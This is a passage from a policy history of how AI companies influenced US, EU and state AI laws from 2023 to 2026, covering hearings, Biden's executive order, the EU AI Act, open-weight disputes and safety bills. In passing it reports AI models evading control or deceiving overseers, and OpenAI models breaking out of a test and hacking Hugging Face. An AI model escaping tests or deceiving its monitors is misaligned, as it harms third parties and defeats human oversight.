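The officials who met Casagrande therefore saw a vivid demonstration of a danger whose size nobody had measured well. They still learned something that public use of ChatGPT could not have taught them. They needed an expert to explain what they were looking at, because ordinary users do not know which answers about biology are dangerous, and a company that has filtered out such answers has no reason to advertise them. Altman's dinner guests, by contrast, could have found out most of what they learned for themselves.

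Anthropic also did not need a product to get this evidence. Gryphon started work in February, a month before Anthropic released Claude. Gryphon needed a capable model and a developer willing to let outsiders test it. ChatGPT's release probably still helped, because officials who had never heard of chatbots might not have made time for a briefing about them.

### The commitments of July

On 21 July Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. They appear in White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to:

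- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts
- share information on managing risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to mark AI-made content, such as watermarks
- publish what their systems can and cannot do
- prioritise research on risks to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

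Many AI companies already did red teaming, one of the voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* said the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so the companies did not have to change the products they were then selling. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments were a valuable first step but that binding regulation had to follow.

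Anthropic wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for and join in" the commitments, and it singled out the testing for biological and cyber risks. This is a direct claim to have influenced the content of a policy. The claim is credible because Anthropic had spent six months on this kind of testing, but the company had an interest in making it. In May, Blumenthal had already asked for testing before release.

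The White House's summary of the voluntary commitments named bias, discrimination and privacy as research priorities but did not mention alignment. Work on controlling more capable systems was still left to each company. OpenAI, for example, announced a research team called Superalignment the same month. Eight more companies joined the commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

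### Executive Order 14110

The administration said in its July announcement that it was already developing an executive order. Biden signed the order in October, making part of the voluntary testing regime a legal duty. The order (Federal Register, 2023) relies on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The order listed three ways a model might do so: by making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. The third is a loss-of-control risk, although the order dealt mostly with misuse.

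Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Developers had to describe their training plans, protection of the model's weights and test results. They did not need permission to train or release a model, and a bad test result did not by itself oblige them to hold one back.

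| Request | July commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for the most capable models (OpenAI) | No | No, but a duty to report |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities (OpenAI) | Yes, voluntary | Federal guidelines, and a duty to report results |
| Biological and cyber testing (Anthropic) | Yes, voluntary | Yes, named in the reporting duty |
| Disclosure of AI-made content (OpenAI and others) | Yes, voluntary | Guidance on labelling, and labels for federal content |
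| Rules for uses and not for the technology (IBM) | No | Partly, through tasks for agencies in particular sectors |
| An international agency (Marcus and OpenAI) | No, but talks with 20 countries | No |

The executive order included the testing OpenAI had asked for but not the licensing. One of its phrases closely resembles Altman's testimony. Until the government had issued testing guidance, developers were to report any tests they had done on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation," and Altman had given self-replication as an example to Senator Kennedy. Officials may have taken the phrase from him, but other people who studied dangerous capabilities shared the concern, so it may have come from any of them. When Altman discussed disclosing AI-made content, he told the senators he was agreeing with someone else's suggestion.

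Three parts of the order can be linked to Casagrande's work, with varying confidence. The closest match is in the same interim clause, which required developers to report any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. Anthropic had paid for such tests. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to study the misuse of AI for such weapons and to consult AI laboratories and outside evaluators, a description that fits Gryphon. It directed the Pentagon to commission a separate study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

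The third part of the order called for a framework to screen the customers and purchases of companies that make custom synthetic DNA. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it. Casagrande's box of ingredients illustrated the case for checking what suppliers sell and to whom, but the idea of screening predated his briefing, since the order told officials to build on existing government guidance. OpenAI, RAND and an Oxford researcher had also warned about AI and biology, and senators introduced a bill on the subject in July.

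Even so, the biological clauses are probably the clearest example from 2023 of a developer's work affecting the content of a federal rule. Anthropic saw why governments would be receptive to the subject. It wrote in July that they already knew about national security, and it hoped the same testing methods would later help with less familiar problems such as deception by AI systems.

The order was easier on smaller developers than critics of licensing had feared. GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that Altman had wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, and the order's threshold based on computing power did that. The reporting requirements fell on OpenAI and its main rivals, though filing reports is a light burden for a company that can afford to train such a model.

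Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without ChatGPT. His administration had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* the month before the launch, and in an earlier order he told agencies to root out discrimination in their use of AI. But he seems much less likely to have required reports on frontier models in 2023 if few people had heard of them.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

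While Altman was asking governments to regulate AI, his company was trying to soften the EU's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law then under discussion. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents Perrigo obtained about the company's contacts with European officials. Most of the lobbying they describe took place before ChatGPT's launch. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission staff in June 2022, and the company sent officials a seven-page paper that September.

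The draft law set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and records that let people trace how a system worked. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk merely because someone could use them in high-risk ways. It also asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for a human's, and to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

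The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it left out the disputed amendment. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had requested the paper and that the law had changed substantially since.

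The outcome matched OpenAI's requests more closely than anything in Washington did, but OpenAI may not have been decisive. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing with far more experience. Any influence OpenAI had here came mostly before ChatGPT existed. By the time of the vote, the text also contained separate duties for "foundation models," including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. OpenAI supported this category, which was lighter than the high-risk one. ChatGPT's success had probably made it harder for legislators to leave such models unregulated.

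OpenAI could defend its two positions as consistent. Altman said in November 2023 that he wanted governments to regulate the really capable models and leave the rest of the industry alone, and the company did not consider GPT-3 dangerous enough to need regulation. But there was no bill to create the licence, while the AI Act was on its way to becoming law. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later withdrew the remark. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but would not accept them as a legal minimum.

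OpenAI also gave the European Commission a private demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features on 31 March 2023. An employee explained that developers could tell the system to refuse requests for information on dangerous substances, although researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals. Weeks later Casagrande brought his test tubes to Washington and showed American officials what a chatbot could do in an expert's hands. The presenter chooses what officials see in a private demonstration, and the Commission saw ChatGPT's safeguards presented by the company that sold it.

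### The product and its maker

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. While he was out, a Democratic congressional staffer told Axios that his departure would not change their work. "We write policy based on the products they're producing," the staffer said, and added that another company would become "the poster child."

Considerable evidence supports this. Blumenthal used ChatGPT for his opening speech, and Senator Marsha Blackburn told the hearing she had asked it whether Congress should regulate AI. Neither senator needed Altman to show them how it worked. OpenAI's release had also helped its competitors get into the White House meeting in May. Marcus testified alongside Altman despite having no product.

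But the staffer also said that Altman had "set the tone" for regulation. He may have made a difference at the start, although policymakers who had been working on AI for a year could carry on without him. Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal for licensing is the best sign that he did. The size of OpenAI's lobbying operation does not explain his reception either, since its policy chief led a team of five. However, Microsoft's president said that he and Altman commented on each other's drafts and that the companies coordinated their messages before the White House meeting.

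If the staffer was right, the argument for building leading AI is weaker in one respect. Some company would have taken the seat anyway, so a safety-minded developer gains by taking it only if it asks for something the others would not have. Altman's call for a licence arguably met that condition but did not become law. Anthropic was far less famous than OpenAI in 2023, but its biological testing more clearly influenced the order.

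### Revocation

The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. He could end its reporting duty on his own because Congress had never put that duty into law. He then ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Altman appeared before the Senate again that May, and Fortune (2025) reported that he now warned against regulation that would slow American AI down.

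The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term, but that staffing cuts early in Trump's second term depleted this expertise. By August 2026 officials were trying to strengthen the country's defences again, partly because they feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create. In June, Trump had signed a new order under which companies could submit their most powerful models for government review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described the new review as closely resembling Biden's requirement, except that it was voluntary.

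## Models anyone can download: Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek

OpenAI and Anthropic kept control of the models they showed officials in 2023. The French start-up Mistral, Facebook's owner Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave up that control by publishing open-weight models. A developer that does this may gain users who would lose out if a government restricted the model, and its home country may come to see the company as a national asset.

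### Mistral and the last months of the EU's AI Act

Mistral talked to senior officials before it released its first model. The company started in April 2023, and little more than two months later its representatives discussed generative AI with Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September and said in the announcement that the model had no moderation mechanism.

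Connections and national ambition explain this access better than any product does. Mistral's co-founder and main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs, and in that post he had said Europe needed more AI regulation. But in 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty." Germany favoured its own company, Aleph Alpha, whose representatives met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

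The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act also applied its duties for foundation models to open models. On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any such rules in a committee of member states. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, reported that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance.

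The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the law. Euractiv (2023) described the plan as "mandatory self-regulation", initially without sanctions. Stricter rules would apply only to high-risk applications. Fortune (2023) interpreted this to mean that the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Mistral denied trying to block the law, but it too wanted legislators to regulate applications, not models.

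Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after 36 hours of talks. That same day Mistral posted a download link for Mixtral, a much stronger model, too late to affect the text. The final Act treats a model as open if its licence lets people freely use, modify and distribute it and its developer publishes the weights and information on the model's design and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk." The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

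| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction and incident reports | No | No | Yes |

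Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde that the result was "perfectly manageable for us." According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold when the Act was about to pass.

The AI Act's exemption for open models is one of the stronger cases of a developer influencing the wording of a law. Parliament's June text covered open models, but the final text exempted most of them. In between, France and Germany argued that the law would hurt companies such as Mistral. But France, Germany and Italy failed to keep binding rules for models out of the Act. Others had also asked for an exemption, including the software platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, which published a joint paper on it in July. Aleph Alpha's success with the German government suggests that being a national champion mattered more than having a popular open model.

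Some of the benefit went to American companies. In February 2024 Microsoft said it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute its models. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating this partnership while it lobbied. Participants in the talks told the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that the big American companies had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. Legislators who had softened the law for the sake of European sovereignty had reason to feel misled.

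Mistral used its influence to reduce its legal duties, and it made its safety promises after legislators had settled the EU's AI Act. In May 2024, it and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, among other commitments. In 2025, it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how to comply with the Act.

### Llama and the developers who depended on it

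Meta already had influence in Washington through its large lobbying operation. Llama, its family of open-weight models, also gave it allies with better reputations than its own.

In February 2023 Meta offered the first Llama model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights. In June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who would propose licensing for powerful models that September, wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the danger. Meta still moved further towards open release. It made Llama 2 free for most commercial uses in July, and in December it founded the AI Alliance with IBM and more than 50 other organisations, including start-ups and universities.

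Meta could now argue that restrictions on open weights would hurt thousands of small developers. By August 2025, people had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). The essay's case for openness is mostly about these users. A hospital or small business can adapt an open model to its own work, inspect it for flaws and keep its data from the developer.

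Biden's executive order had told the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The department took public comments in early 2024 and published its report on 30 July. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but collect evidence, test models and prepare to act if the danger grew. The department judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

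The report suited Meta, but Meta's influence on it is hard to establish. Meta released Llama 3.1, its strongest model yet, about four months after the comment period closed and a week before the report was published, so that release can hardly have shaped the conclusions. Earlier versions of Llama may have done so, because they were the best-known American models that a restriction would have made unavailable. However, academic researchers with no model to protect had already proposed judging open models by marginal risk. And because the outcome that favoured Meta was the absence of a rule, there is no rule whose wording could be traced to the company.

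Developers who want cheap models that they can modify have an interest in open weights, whoever publishes them, so their support was not tied to Meta. The newsletter Technically reports that Llama's share of new models that developers built on existing ones fell from about 40% in late 2023 to about 10% in March 2026, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took over.

Meta tested Llama 3.1 for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, published filters that developers could add, and joined the Seoul commitments. But it published its safety framework long after its rivals, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU code that Mistral accepted. That summer it delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed. It cited new safety concerns, though advocates of restriction had been raising them for years. Meta also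 had a commercial reason to stop giving away its best work, so its motive is hard to judge.

### DeepSeek R1 and its interpreters

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released its first. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell almost 20%.

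On the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report. In February he was among the business leaders who met President Xi Jinping. The first invitation must have predated R1's fame, but officials already had reason to notice the company because its previous model, V3, had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. There is no public sign that Liang used either meeting to change a rule on AI.

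In Washington the release set off a reaction that DeepSeek had not asked for and could not direct. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and legislators introduced bills to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Officials then spent months considering broader measures, as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) later revealed. They discussed:

- putting several Chinese developers on a trade blacklist
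- warning American companies against Chinese models
- making companies that hosted such models liable for breaches
- using supply-chain powers against Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these efforts. Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish their own open models.

DeepSeek's American rivals cited R1 in support of requests they were already making. Dario Amodei argued within days that R1 made limits on chip exports to China more important. In March, when the White House invited proposals for the Action Plan, Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and for government testing of foreign and domestic models, and noted that R1 readily answered questions about biological weapons. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled and said R1 proved that the American lead was narrow. It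 wanted relief from US states' AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Advocates of open models concluded that the United States should publish more weights.

DeepSeek's R1 had a large effect on American policy debate, but DeepSeek gained almost none of the resulting influence. That went to people who could explain the release to officials, and they drew incompatible lessons from it. The release showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier and give the result away. This fits both a case for export controls and a case for less regulation, so the release did little to settle their disagreement.

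DeepSeek showed little sign that its prominence had made it more careful. It signed safety commitments alongside 16 other Chinese companies in December 2024, before it released R1. Its original paper on R1 barely covered safety, although the version published in *Nature* in September 2025 added a safety evaluation. Independent tests have found that the safety rules of Chinese open models are far easier to bypass than those of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

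### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

The argument returned in stronger form on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places the model within one generation of the leading American models. Before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, parts of the Trump administration revived the measures they had failed to pass in 2025. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training another model on Fable's output.

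That month Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two rivals had aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." A source close to the administration told Axios that leading developers or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

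Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised a response. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The letter acknowledges that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Mistral, Meta and OpenAI all signed. OpenAI's signature is some evidence against the report of a united front.

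Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He asked instead for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

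Amodei's denial does not necessarily contradict the reports. He denied wanting to ban a category of models, while the Times described pressure for restrictions on Chinese companies, and he openly supports two policies that would hold those companies back. Axios' anonymous source referred to "labs or their allies," which could mean many people. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest that no statement can remove, because it would gain customers from the measures it recommends on security grounds. The signatories had interests too, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs an open model, and companies such as Replit, which build products on other developers' models, want those models to be cheap.

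The commercial quarrel also involves a factual question, whether wide access to a dangerous capability helps defenders or attackers more. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. Newer evidence comes from computer security. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an experiment from October 2026 in which the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but they still have to get the repair to every user.

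The two sides are closer on testing than their rhetoric suggests. The AI Frontiers essay, which opposes keeping open models behind the frontier, accepts that the government could if necessary require outside evaluations before release. It objects to rules that make developers liable for what strangers do with a model, because developers of open models, unlike those of closed ones, cannot monitor their users. A testing requirement would therefore cause little controversy until a model failed. The developer of a closed model could then add filters and try again, but users could remove most safeguards from an open model.

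### What Washington did, and who gained

The administration backed away from sanctions after the companies' campaign, according to the Times. In August it agreed with leading developers on a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reported that the unpublished text says nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House, thought this could help Chinese companies. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some open-model developers feared customers would prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval.

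Moonshot had released the model that started the dispute, but lobbying by American companies kept it available. The companies had practical reasons. A congressional report discussed in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) found that 60% of American requests in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that directs users to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. It also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much. In November, the administration was still looking for a response. Officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage that use without restricting it, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

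### The gap between open and closed models

How much this matters for safety depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate below comes from Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

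| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |

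The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on tests with secret questions, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests, which developers can train for. Developers of closed models may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the Chinese developers' gap to nine months.

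By any of these figures, a safeguard that applies only to closed models gives defenders less than a year before people can download a comparable model. Amodei concluded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part.

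## Safety bills from 2024 to 2026: what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

A developer's response to a bill that is close to passing is better evidence of its intentions than a friendly hearing, because the company has to tell legislators which duties it would accept. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took positions on safety bills in California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Congress. Several of their letters are public, so readers can compare what each company requested with what legislators then changed.

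### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, including a way to shut down the whole system
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable catastrophic harm
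- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- pay an outside auditor to check its compliance

Penalties under SB 1047 could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for repeat offences. The bill could have kept a model off the market, whereas Biden's executive order had only required reports. The version before the Assembly in July 2024 would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue for large penalties before anything had gone wrong.

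In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it requested. It agreed that companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks, but objected to officials prescribing safety measures while researchers were still working out which ones were effective. Anthropic proposed that each developer publish a safety plan of its own design. Under this proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if the developer failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would make the developer more likely to be liable.

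Some of Anthropic's evidence came from releasing products. Anthropic wrote that it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to two major launches, and that the first had exposed many ambiguities in the text, which company leaders had spent months drafting. A campaign group could have argued that the science was immature, but it would have had no experience of running such a policy to report.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares these amendments with Anthropic's main requests.

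| Anthropic's request | What legislators did | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or imminent risk | Weaker |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main powers to an existing agency | Slightly weaker |
| Consider the quality of a safety plan when judging liability | Added this | Clearer incentive |
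| Make developers publish their safety plans | Added this, along with audit reports | Stronger |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed them | Weaker |
| Remove a rule on uniform pricing | Removed it | Little effect on safety |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Eased the rules for contractors only | Slightly weaker |
| Remove customer checks by cloud companies | Kept them | None |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Kept the shorter deadline | None |

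Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* named Anthropic as the source of the amendment that ended lawsuits before harm occurs. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry." According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he had already promised to revisit enforcement and whistleblower protection. Anthropic was therefore pressing for changes on those points from a legislator who was open to them.

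The liability clause is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the drafting. Anthropic had asked that the quality of a company's safety plan be a factor in deciding whether it had taken "reasonable care," and the amended bill included nearly the same provision. Wiener conceded slightly more on fines than Anthropic had requested, since the company would have kept penalties for developers that lied about their plans. The amendments reduced the state's power to act before a disaster but gave the public more information about what developers were doing.

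### Two letters and a veto

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill. He described it as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He also called the burden on companies like his feasible, which was useful to the bill's supporters because opponents had been predicting that it would cripple the industry.

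OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and similar weapons were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. It supported federal bills instead, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was largely right, since the letter mentions the bill's safety protocols and oversight board mainly to argue that a state should not be in charge of them.

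Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, the outcome OpenAI wanted, but he did not adopt its main argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. Both companies preferred rules that applied only to the largest developers, so this reasoning came from neither of them. OpenAI had noted in its letter that Nancy Pelosi and other California members of Congress opposed the bill. Their opposition explains the veto at least as plausibly as OpenAI's does.

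Anthropic's amendments did not persuade the governor to sign the bill. A full endorsement might have, but nothing in his message suggests that he was waiting for one.

### SB 53, the narrower successor

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to head a working group on frontier models. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. Newsom signed the bill that September. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state sets no standard that the framework must meet.

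SB 53 addresses loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer, and developers must report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company can meet these requirements without making progress on alignment, but it has to explain publicly how it handles the problem.

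The law closely resembles what Anthropic proposed a year earlier. It lets companies write their own safety plans, forbids misleading statements about them, gives companies 15 days to report most incidents and creates no new regulator. But it omits what Anthropic called the core of its 2024 proposal, which was to make developers share liability if their poor safety plans contribute to a catastrophe. The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible, since the working group had reached similar conclusions and three advocacy groups sponsored the bill.

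Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, these changes responded to "opposition concerns," and the opponents it names are business associations. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, days after the last major amendments. *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published by The Decoder, quotes the company as saying that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

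OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just signed both. The final law lets the state accept federal rules as a substitute, but only if they are at least as strict.

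A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security standards throughout. The month before, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could form a "moat" against newer competitors, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument about costs in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not.

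### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course to California's two bills. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. Both companies now say that they supported it, OpenAI in its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) and Anthropic on its *Policy* page. Neither statement links the company to a particular change in the text.

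Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield developers from some liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic backed a rival bill. Both companies then supported SB 315, which requires annual independent safety audits from January 2028, according to Terms.Law (2026). The audits that California had dropped from SB 53 would have started two years later.

Anthropic wanted Massachusetts to go further. It endorsed a version of a state bill that, according to Axios, required independent testing of models every six months, required the findings to be published, and let the attorney general sue developers that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. The state Senate passed its text on 23 July as part of a large economic package (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research,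 and Responsible AI*, 2026). According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*, this text allowed the attorney general to sue but left the question of outside auditors to a commission.

The disagreement sharpened while a conference committee worked on the final bill. The proposed language now required outside evaluations every four months, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). In August, OpenAI wrote to the committee, urging it to copy Illinois instead. By early September, Anthropic and safety groups supported the language, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

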